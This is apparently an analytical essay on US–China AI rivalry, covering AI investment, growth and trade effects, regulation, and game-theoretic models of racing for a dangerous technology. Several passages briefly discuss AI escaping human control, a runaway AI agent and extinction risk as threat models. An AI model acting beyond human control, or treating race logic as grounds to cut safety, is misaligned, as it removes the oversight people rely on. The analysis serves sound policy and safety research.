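In the model, whether the American build-up would help or hurt growth depends on the values chosen. Raising military spending from 3.1% to 4.5% of GDP, roughly what the extra $350 billion would have done, lowers annual growth by 0.06 percentage points with the main values but raises it by 0.10 points in the American version. The model therefore can't settle the question, but it shows which values economists would need to measure.

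Chakraborty also simulates a war in which the American military burden doubles from 3.5% to 7% of GDP and growth falls from about 3.5% to 2.4%. Almost all of that fall comes from a separate assumption that war destroys an extra 1% of American capital each year. The larger military burden accounts for only about 0.1 percentage points.

The model is more informative if military research is assumed to have no effect on productivity. Each extra percentage point of GDP spent on the military then lowers annual growth by 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points. Military spending would have to rise by about 6.5 to 8% of GDP to cut growth by half a point, as in the imagined cold war. That would take American military spending to around 10% of GDP or more, a level last seen in the 1950s.

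## The AI race, paid for mostly by private companies

In 2013 Kawoomba assumed that governments outspend companies on research, so a frightened government could change the pace of technology almost by itself. The US federal government did outspend companies in 1964, when it paid for two-thirds of American research, but companies overtook it around 1980. According to the National Science Foundation, the federal share had fallen to about 27% by 2013 and below a fifth by 2023, when companies paid for about three-quarters. The gap between company and government spending is even wider in AI.

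### Who pays for AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). It is also about five times the $145.7 billion Congress authorized for weapons research in 2026.

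However, a data centre is not research. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on chips, servers and other computing equipment, and the rest on property and power supply. Many of those machines will spend their lives answering customers' questions. The research spending that companies report in their accounts is a fairer match for the Pentagon's research budget:

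| Spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Four companies' buildings and equipment, 2026 | 720–740 |
| Four companies' reported research, 2024 | about 211 |
| The same without Amazon | about 123 |
| Pentagon weapons research, authorized for 2026 | 145.7 |

Amazon's figure includes the cost of running its computer systems, so the total without Amazon is safer to use. Without Amazon, private research spending about equals military research spending, although the companies have increased theirs since 2024.

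Neither total is only for AI. Google also develops phones, and most of the Pentagon's research money goes on aircraft, missiles and other conventional weapons. The Pentagon requested only $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, including purchases. Company research budgets also leave out much of the equipment that researchers use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training rather than on serving users. So companies almost certainly outspend the Pentagon on AI research, but by much less than the fivefold gap between the totals.

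Kawoomba's assumption is closer to the truth in China. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would spend up to 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) on AI infrastructure that year, with about 400 billion yuan coming from the government and only about $24 billion from the big internet companies. Rebecca Patterson likewise says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* that China can rely more on public money and the United States more on private money. But in February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times as much as the 60-billion-yuan AI fund that the government had set up a month earlier.

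A race that investors pay for can also end for financial reasons. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American build-out will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the United States now spends on its military. But in 2026 the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle will probably exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so these companies increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors. If those investors lose faith in AI profits, the build-out could shrink within a year or two, whatever China is doing.

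### What the boom has done to growth

AI, the technology at the centre of the rivalry, is helping to hold up growth, which Kawoomba expected the rivalry to slow. In its October 2026 outlook, the IMF said AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecasts for countries that build AI platforms and especially for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said the boom could add half a point to a full point to growth in Asia's advanced economies, according to APA's *IWF-Chefin* (2026).

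Trade has gained even more. World trade in semiconductors, servers and other AI-related goods grew by 16% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026, according to Keaten (2026) in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*. These goods accounted for 47% of the growth in goods trade in early 2026. However, these figures are in money terms, and memory chip prices have risen. According to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026), world goods trade rose by 15% in value but only 3.5% in volume in the first half of 2026.

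The boom has done much less for the American economy than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated it with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that 75% of the extra investment was imported. Imported servers count as investment, but the national accounts subtract them again as imports, so the direct effect is

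extra investment × (1 − imported share) = 1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP.

The full simulation, which also includes knock-on spending and higher interest rates, gives about the same result. Adding the stock market boom that came with the build-out doubles the effect to 0.6%, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth are much larger when they leave out imports. In 2025 Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of that year. But Fortune (2025) reported that he guessed lower interest rates and electricity prices would have made up about half of the lost growth without the boom. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Federal Reserve economists found that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage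 points of that, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

There are also signs that private AI spending, rather than government spending, is crowding out other investment. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that spending on building factories fell by 22% in a year. AI may not be the only cause, since tariffs have made building materials more expensive and a boom in building subsidized chip factories was already ending.

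An effect of 0.3% is more than twice the largest loss in the range Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal give as their main estimate for the 2025 tariffs. But it counts against Kawoomba only if rivalry with China caused the boom, and most of the boom probably had other causes. The companies are mainly competing with each other for customers. When Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October 2026, for example, it blamed late deliveries of computing capacity. If rivalry caused a quarter of the build-out, it would have added less than 0.1% to American GDP.

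American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025 despite the boom. The World Trade Organization found that the two countries were decoupling faster, even though wider divisions between rival blocs had eased. President Trump exempted most AI equipment from his global tariffs, so it enters the United States almost duty-free, according to the Cato Institute. The United States has therefore remained open to foreign suppliers of the technology it most wants to lead in, much as it traded freely with its allies during the Cold War.

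Growth will depend more on whether AI makes workers more productive, and so far there is little sign that it does. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appears small. They think most of the recent rise in productivity has causes that predate generative AI. In an optimistic IMF scenario where AI investment pays off well, world GDP in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in the main forecast. China's would be 0.7% higher, according to the China Securities Journal's Chinese-language summary (2026). These gains would be modest, but both the United States and China would benefit.

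### How rivalry changes what gets built

Governments pay for little of the AI boom, but they can steer some of the work. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order described a race for global technology dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train scientific AI models on the data, and build AI agents that can propose hypotheses and run automated experiments. The priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and chips.

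The comparison with the Manhattan Project exaggerates the programme's funding. The order provided no new funds, and the department announced $320 million of investments in December 2025. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money. But the laboratories have decades of data that no company owns, including results from nuclear weapons research. The programme is a clear case of rivalry shaping dual-use research, and if it succeeds, much of the benefit will go to civilian industry.

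Military contracts with AI companies are also small. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they are worth at most $800 million, roughly what the four biggest spenders now invest in buildings and equipment every ten hours. That is too little for the Pentagon to set the pace of AI, but it can influence the terms on which companies sell.

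In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to secure American military dominance in AI. He wanted the military to start using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The next month Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit, and Anthropic sued.

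This is some of the best evidence that competition between states can weaken safety limits, because a government punished a company for keeping them. But China may not have been the reason, since the administration also objected in principle to a supplier deciding how the military may use what it buys, and might have done so without a foreign rival.

China's military buys AI from a wide range of suppliers too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 2,900 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but universities and private firms with no declared state ownership also won many contracts. This suggests that China has put military-civil fusion into practice in procurement. However, the notices don't show how well the products work, and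 the military keeps its most sensitive contracts secret.

### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies often argue that safety rules would let China win. Trump's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, recommended removing regulations that slow AI down. On his first day back in office, Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI, ending its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing the race with adversaries.

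The argument doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although supporters of the ban had warned about losing to China. The argument is also incomplete, because China regulates AI too. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules are largely about political content, so they may do little for safety, but they show that a country can regulate its developers and remain close behind the leader.

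Chinese competition sped up American releases in one well-documented case. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed almost as well as the best American ones and apparently needed far less computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly welcomed the new competitor and said his company would bring some releases forward. But a strong model from a French company might have had the same effect. Earlier releases could leave less time for safety testing, though Altman didn't say OpenAI had cut any testing time.

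Much of the other evidence is officials and executives saying they must hurry because of China. They may believe it, but a company that wants lighter regulation or cheaper electricity would say the same thing even if it were not worried about China.

### Whether there is one race

The Bennett School argues that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and that people wrongly assume their countries are in the same fight. If OpenAI loses customers to Google, the United States loses nothing. In an interview in Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, Furman adds that the race has no finish line and that each country will learn from the other's discoveries. He compares better AI models to faster cars. A racing driver can use a car that does 500 miles an hour, but most people would get by just as well with one that does 100.

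The two countries may also have different goals. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a podcast with Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, discusses how and why their AI strategies differ. Chinese policy puts more weight on cheap, openly published models and industrial uses, while the leading American companies spend far more on building the most capable systems.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, go further and argue that talk of a race helps create one. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, another of the chips Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. American officials took R1's success as evidence that the export controls had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had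 failed and that China should rely on itself. Users of the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and many Americans on Reddit were more interested in Nvidia's share price.

Liu and Widder argue that officials use the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. They compare this to the security dilemma. The comparison is a convincing account of how people interpret events, but it can't show how much less the two governments would have spent if they had described AI differently. The American companies began their data-centre boom well before R1 appeared.

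The AI race can be worth taking seriously even if it has no finish line. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one, such as the Anglo-German naval race, where the aim is not to fall behind at any point. They worry that if China's leaders had a lead and expected to lose it, they might see a shrinking opportunity to attack Taiwan. This applies Copeland's argument about expected trade to technology. It assumes that a lead in AI quickly becomes a lead in military power, and that a government can tell when it is ahead. Both assumptions are doubtful when the two countries' best models are only months apart.

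Furman accepts part of their case. He says that for cybersecurity and military espionage, having the best model matters and the second best may not be enough. So the two states may be in a real race over a few military uses, within a much larger commercial contest that can benefit both.

### Why spreading AI may matter more than inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power relative to its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, more widely than they do. The usual explanation is that a country pulls ahead by dominating the most exciting new industry, which Ding argues is the wrong thing for governments to compete over.

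Ding tests the two explanations on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread through more of the American economy, and Japan never caught up.

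Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen with AI. If a technology raises the output of those who use it, then

gain for the economy = share of the economy using it × gain for each user

Suppose the leading country's AI raises users' output by 10% but only a fifth of its economy uses it. The economy gains 2%. A rival with a worse model that raises output by only 8% gains 3.2% if it reaches two-fifths of the economy. (These numbers are invented.)

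On this view, some popular measures of who is winning matter less than they seem to. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast cites an estimate that 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones. Ding would put more weight on how many ordinary engineers can adapt AI to a hospital or a factory. China's government seems to agree. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although it will be hard to tell real use from nominal adoption by firms.

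Ding and Allan Dafoe made a related argument about armies in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed warfare over decades, through factories, communications and many smaller inventions. Countries with strong civilian electrical industries benefited most. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that sacrifices growth to speed up military AI may weaken its military in the long run. Kawoomba's two effects would be hard to separate, because a cold war that slowed the spread of AI through the economy would eventually slow its military use too.

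But this history covers only a few cases, and the United States had other advantages, such as its size and its distance from the world wars. AI may also spread much faster than machine tools did, because companies can use a new model over the internet the day it comes out. Ding's argument applies least to cyberattacks, where a small team with a better model could do serious damage before AI had changed the wider economy.

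### Talks on limits

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Liu and Widder note that the White House calls the subject "superintelligence". Such a channel requires no inspections and doesn't slow research, but it could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack.

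At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents discussed AI again. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published account of the meeting.

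Governments have also moved slowly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, but the conference did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

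Even a binding treaty would be difficult to enforce. A drone that waits for a human to approve an attack can be physically identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Inspecting every drone in a warehouse would therefore reveal little about how an army planned to use them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme, and a change in software would be far easier to hide than that programme's 50 laboratories and factories.

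## Models of growth, safety and racing for a risky technology

A government racing for a dangerous technology can give up safety for speed. How much it gives up depends partly on its country's wealth and partly on what its rival does. Economists have mostly modelled the effect of wealth, while political scientists have mostly modelled the effect of rivalry, so no single model tests all of Kawoomba's claim.

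### Whether slower growth buys time

Yudkowsky argued for slower economic growth in 2013 because he thought growth speeds up unsafe AI more than it speeds up safety research. In his view, safety research needs a long chain of insights, each of which has to wait for the one before, so extra researchers can't speed it up much. Builders of unsafe AI can divide their work among many teams and use computing power to make up for what they don't understand, and growth pays for more teams and computers. He preferred a world in which unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035.

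One reply objected that this relies on a long list of claims, none of which deserves a probability above one half, and put the chance that all of them hold at less than 1%. If there were seven independent claims at 50% each, that chance would be 0.8%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event, even the Moon landings, look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He argued that this is misleading because some steps turn out to be unnecessary and others become likely once the earlier ones have happened. At 90% each, the chance that all seven claims hold would be 48%, so this part of the dispute depends on the probability people assign to each claim.

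The reply's further point, that growth would have only a small effect even if every claim were true, is harder to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research on powerful AI uses one unit of resources this year, that its budget grows with the economy, and that unsafe AI takes 40 units in total. Unsafe AI arrives after about 26.4 years if the economy grows at 3%, and after 27.8 years if it grows at 2.5%, a delay of about 17 months. But if a cold war caused that slowdown and also doubled the share of output going to this research, unsafe AI would arrive after about 16 years, ten years sooner than without the cold war. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about an ordinary recession but wrong about Kawoomba's example.

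Other commenters doubted that a slowdown would help even without a cold war. One pointed out that slowing all research equally delays both safe and unsafe AI and leaves their order unchanged. Another expected people in a stagnating democracy to take more technological risks to try to restore growth, and to listen less to those urging caution.

### How wealth can buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's. They start from the hazard rate, the yearly chance that human activity causes extinction or something equally bad and permanent. If X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years, then

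chance of long-term survival = e^(−X)

Stopping technological progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. If technology stopped advancing and the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and no chance of lasting forever, because the cumulative hazard would grow without limit. If the hazard rate will eventually fall towards zero, faster progress helps, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

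But the hazard rate might never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why it could, using a model in which society can give up consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = δ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. The rest is given up for safety, including the benefits lost when products are banned. The constant δ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how quickly new technology adds to it, and β measures how well giving up consumption reduces it. The model assumes that β is greater than α, so a society that put all its gains from new technology into safety would become safer.

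A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety because it badly needs the consumption. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has a more valuable future to lose, so it starts to cut x. The hazard rate rises and then falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development.

Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, one more unit becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Long-term survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. In the long run, the hazard rate then falls each year by

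growth rate of technology × (β − α)(γ − 1) ÷ (β + γ − 1)

In the main simulation, technology grows at 2% a year, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4% a year. Consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, because people give up so much for safety. The hazard rate is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values partly to make the curve easy to see.

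The simulation also gives rough estimates for both parts of Kawoomba's example. If a cold war slowed technological growth from 2% to 1.5% for ten years, technology would end up two and a half years behind and the chance of survival would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. Weapons research would do the same damage if it added 0.03 percentage points to the yearly hazard over that decade. In this model the slowdown is harmful, but a small increase in danger from weapons could easily do more harm.

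The argument for faster growth applies only when all technologies speed up together, but an arms race favours the dangerous ones. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, safety improves on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

The danger may also come more from trying out new technologies than from having them. Without any safety policy, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1), where ζ measures how sharply danger rises with speed. If ζ is 1, each experiment is a separate gamble and speed makes no difference, but if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. A race could easily push ζ above 1, since researchers in a hurry have less time to learn from one test before running the next. In this version of the model, stopping completely is the safest choice. In the newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth*,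 Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

The assumption most doubtful in a cold war is that a single sensible planner sets safety policy for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard rate from falling. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argued that wealth might not help, because countries that fear conquest may spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are.

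### How much AI risk is worth taking

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar means less to them.

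If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the same measure that decides whether humanity can survive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model:

| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

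When γ is 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the risk outweighs the benefit from the start, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures, so the lesson is how much the answer depends on them.

When γ is greater than 1, even infinite wealth has limited value. In a second model, where society takes the whole risk at once, it should accept at most a 7.1% chance of extinction in return for infinite consumption if γ is 2, and 2.6% if γ is 3. Better medicine raises the acceptable risk far more than extra consumption does, because longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10%, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, but it rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate.

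Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, because it also prevents all future generations. On their view, the acceptable risk is lower than these figures imply.

The model implies that two rivals with the same values could disagree about AI, although it doesn't include a rival. Suppose γ is 2 and people in one country consume half as much as Americans. Their v is 2.5, so their government should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the American government should accept only 1.7%. Extinction would kill people in both countries, so the government willing to take more risk would in effect decide for both. People in China consume much less than Americans on average, but a Chinese government that worried mainly about staying in power might weigh the risk quite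 differently.

### A race between two states

A simple example shows what a rival changes. Two states are developing a powerful technology, and each can either take care or race. Winning is worth 100, losing 40, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if both take care, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. Two careful states can each expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 66.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.85 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 74.8. The table gives the results for this case and for two with higher risks:

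| Risk if neither, one or both race | Race against a careful rival | Take care against a careful rival | Race against a racing rival | Take care against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 25% | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| 5%, 30%, 40% | 61.6 | 66.5 | 42.0 | 36.4 |
| 5%, 30%, 50% | 61.6 | 66.5 | 35.0 | 36.4 |

At the lowest risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 52.5 each, although they would get 66.5 each if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the simulated tariff war between the two blocs. At the highest risks, each state does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. In the middle row, each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

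More danger can therefore make states more careful. Once racing alone carries a risk of disaster above about 24%, a state with a careful rival does better by being careful too. An ordinary arms race has no such threshold. In the nuclear arms race modelled in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building weapons lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other. Building is always the better choice in that game because the weapons never harm their owner by accident.

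The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing is worth 10 instead of 40, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even at the highest risks in the table. Against a careful rival, it expects 57.4 from racing and 52.3 from taking care, and against a racing rival it expects 27.5 and 19.6. So two states that badly fear defeat may race for a technology that both think has an even chance of destroying them.

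RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies this kind of game to the United States and China. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people.) Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a game to explain why both countries are speeding up, even though standard investment theory implies that people should wait when the outcome is very uncertain. In Tan's game, each side fears that the other will move first.

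### Whether superintelligence is a trap

Racing to build a technology would be self-defeating if the technology were dangerous enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task, is that dangerous. It adopts two assumptions from Americans who want to race for superintelligence: that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their survival.

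If those assumptions are true, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project's data centres before the project succeeds. The rival might instead steal the research, which would erase most of the leading state's lead. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower the rest of their country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

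Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their argument fits payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. They say that neither country would want to build superintelligence if the chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown was "non-negligible". That is too strong, since a 15% risk does not make racing unattractive in the worked example. Their argument works only if the risk is high, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

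Their case is stronger than the example suggests in one way. By cooperation they mean that neither state builds superintelligence, so neither has to lose. If that outcome was worth 90 to each state and a lone racer was certain to win 100 barring disaster, racing alone would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster was below 10%. A state that wants security more than dominance gains little by winning, so even a modest risk could deter it.

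But leaders might underestimate the risk. Suppose a leader thinks the risks in the first two rows of the table are equally likely. Racing against a careful rival then gives an average of 68.2, compared with 66.5 for taking care, so the leader races. A better-informed leader in the other country might also race, simply because they expect the first leader to.

Distrust alone can start a race, even if both leaders know the risks. With the risks in the middle row, a state should race if it thinks there is more than a 47% chance that its rival will. With the payoffs that fit Katzke and Futerman's argument, that threshold rises to 89%. Much of their optimism about cooperation therefore comes from assuming that a race would be far worse than mutual restraint.

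They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so the United States builds it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, so it matters a great deal whether each country can check what the other is doing.

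Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work, because a superintelligence project would need huge amounts of electricity and many chips and researchers. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful. In one of the essays in their *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Both could be right, since an inspector might notice an enormous training project but not how an army uses the finished model.

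In another of the essays, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile, because the rival can use decoys and other delivery methods, and nobody can test such an attack in advance. If he is right, there is much less reason to race and much less reason to attack a country that does. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage could still start a war to prevent it.

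### When falling behind makes a state reckless

In a real race, states make many decisions over time and their positions change. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US–China competition as a series of interactions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when a state that is behind will cut corners on safety.

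In their model, each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version offers a better chance of winning but a greater risk of disaster, which would hurt both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. They call e enmity and set it between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

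A small improvement in safety can make a disaster more likely. In one simulation, where enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead, both states hold back if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds back. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 22% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but lead both states to deploy. Further improvements would reduce the total risk, because both states would already be deploying.

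Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety methods until they reduce the risk substantially. They mention fully autonomous weapons, which governments might start using once they seemed just safe enough. But hostile states are more likely to deploy a dangerous technology however unsafe it is, in which case even small safety improvements help. The argument for holding back safety research is therefore weakest in the kind of cold war Kawoomba described.

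A close race can also be safer than an unequal one. A state that is slightly behind may deploy an immature version of the technology because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. Catching up makes the race safer only if the state badly wants to avoid losing and its immature version has a reasonable chance of working. If enmity is low or the state is hopelessly far behind, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

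For some values of the other parameters, neither state takes any risk if

enmity × chance that a weaker version ends the race ≤ 2 × risk of disaster from deploying it cautiously

When the weaker version has a 10% chance of ending the race and a 1% risk of disaster, both states can wait for full mastery if enmity is at most 0.2. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in the model.

This suggests that the American chip controls, which are meant to keep China behind, could be dangerous. If they leave China only a little behind and more hostile, they could make it more willing to use military AI before the technology is ready. A much larger lead might persuade China to give up, but the two countries' best models are only months apart. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow such gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better.

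The model's results are also more optimistic than they appear, because Stafford and colleagues report the safest outcome when the rules allow several, and real governments may fail to coordinate on it. The model also fixes the pace of research, so rivalry can make states deploy a technology too early but not invent it sooner. It therefore leaves out the part of Kawoomba's claim about faster research.

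### When knowing the rival's progress makes things worse

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, ask whether states behave more safely when they know how far their rivals have got. Each state starts with a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Whatever it spends on safety, it loses in speed:

performance = capability − safety

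The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × performance of 1) ÷ [e^(m × performance of 1) + e^(m × performance of 2)]

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance that this causes no disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

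When both states know each other's capabilities, they learn whether the race is close. If one is far ahead, it can afford to be careful, and its rival has little reason to cut corners. If they are nearly equal, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other. When m is extremely high, the leader's safety is

lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives the leader a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Cutting the lead to 0.09 raises that chance to 90%. These risks are high partly because the model lets states trade away all their safety for speed at a constant rate.

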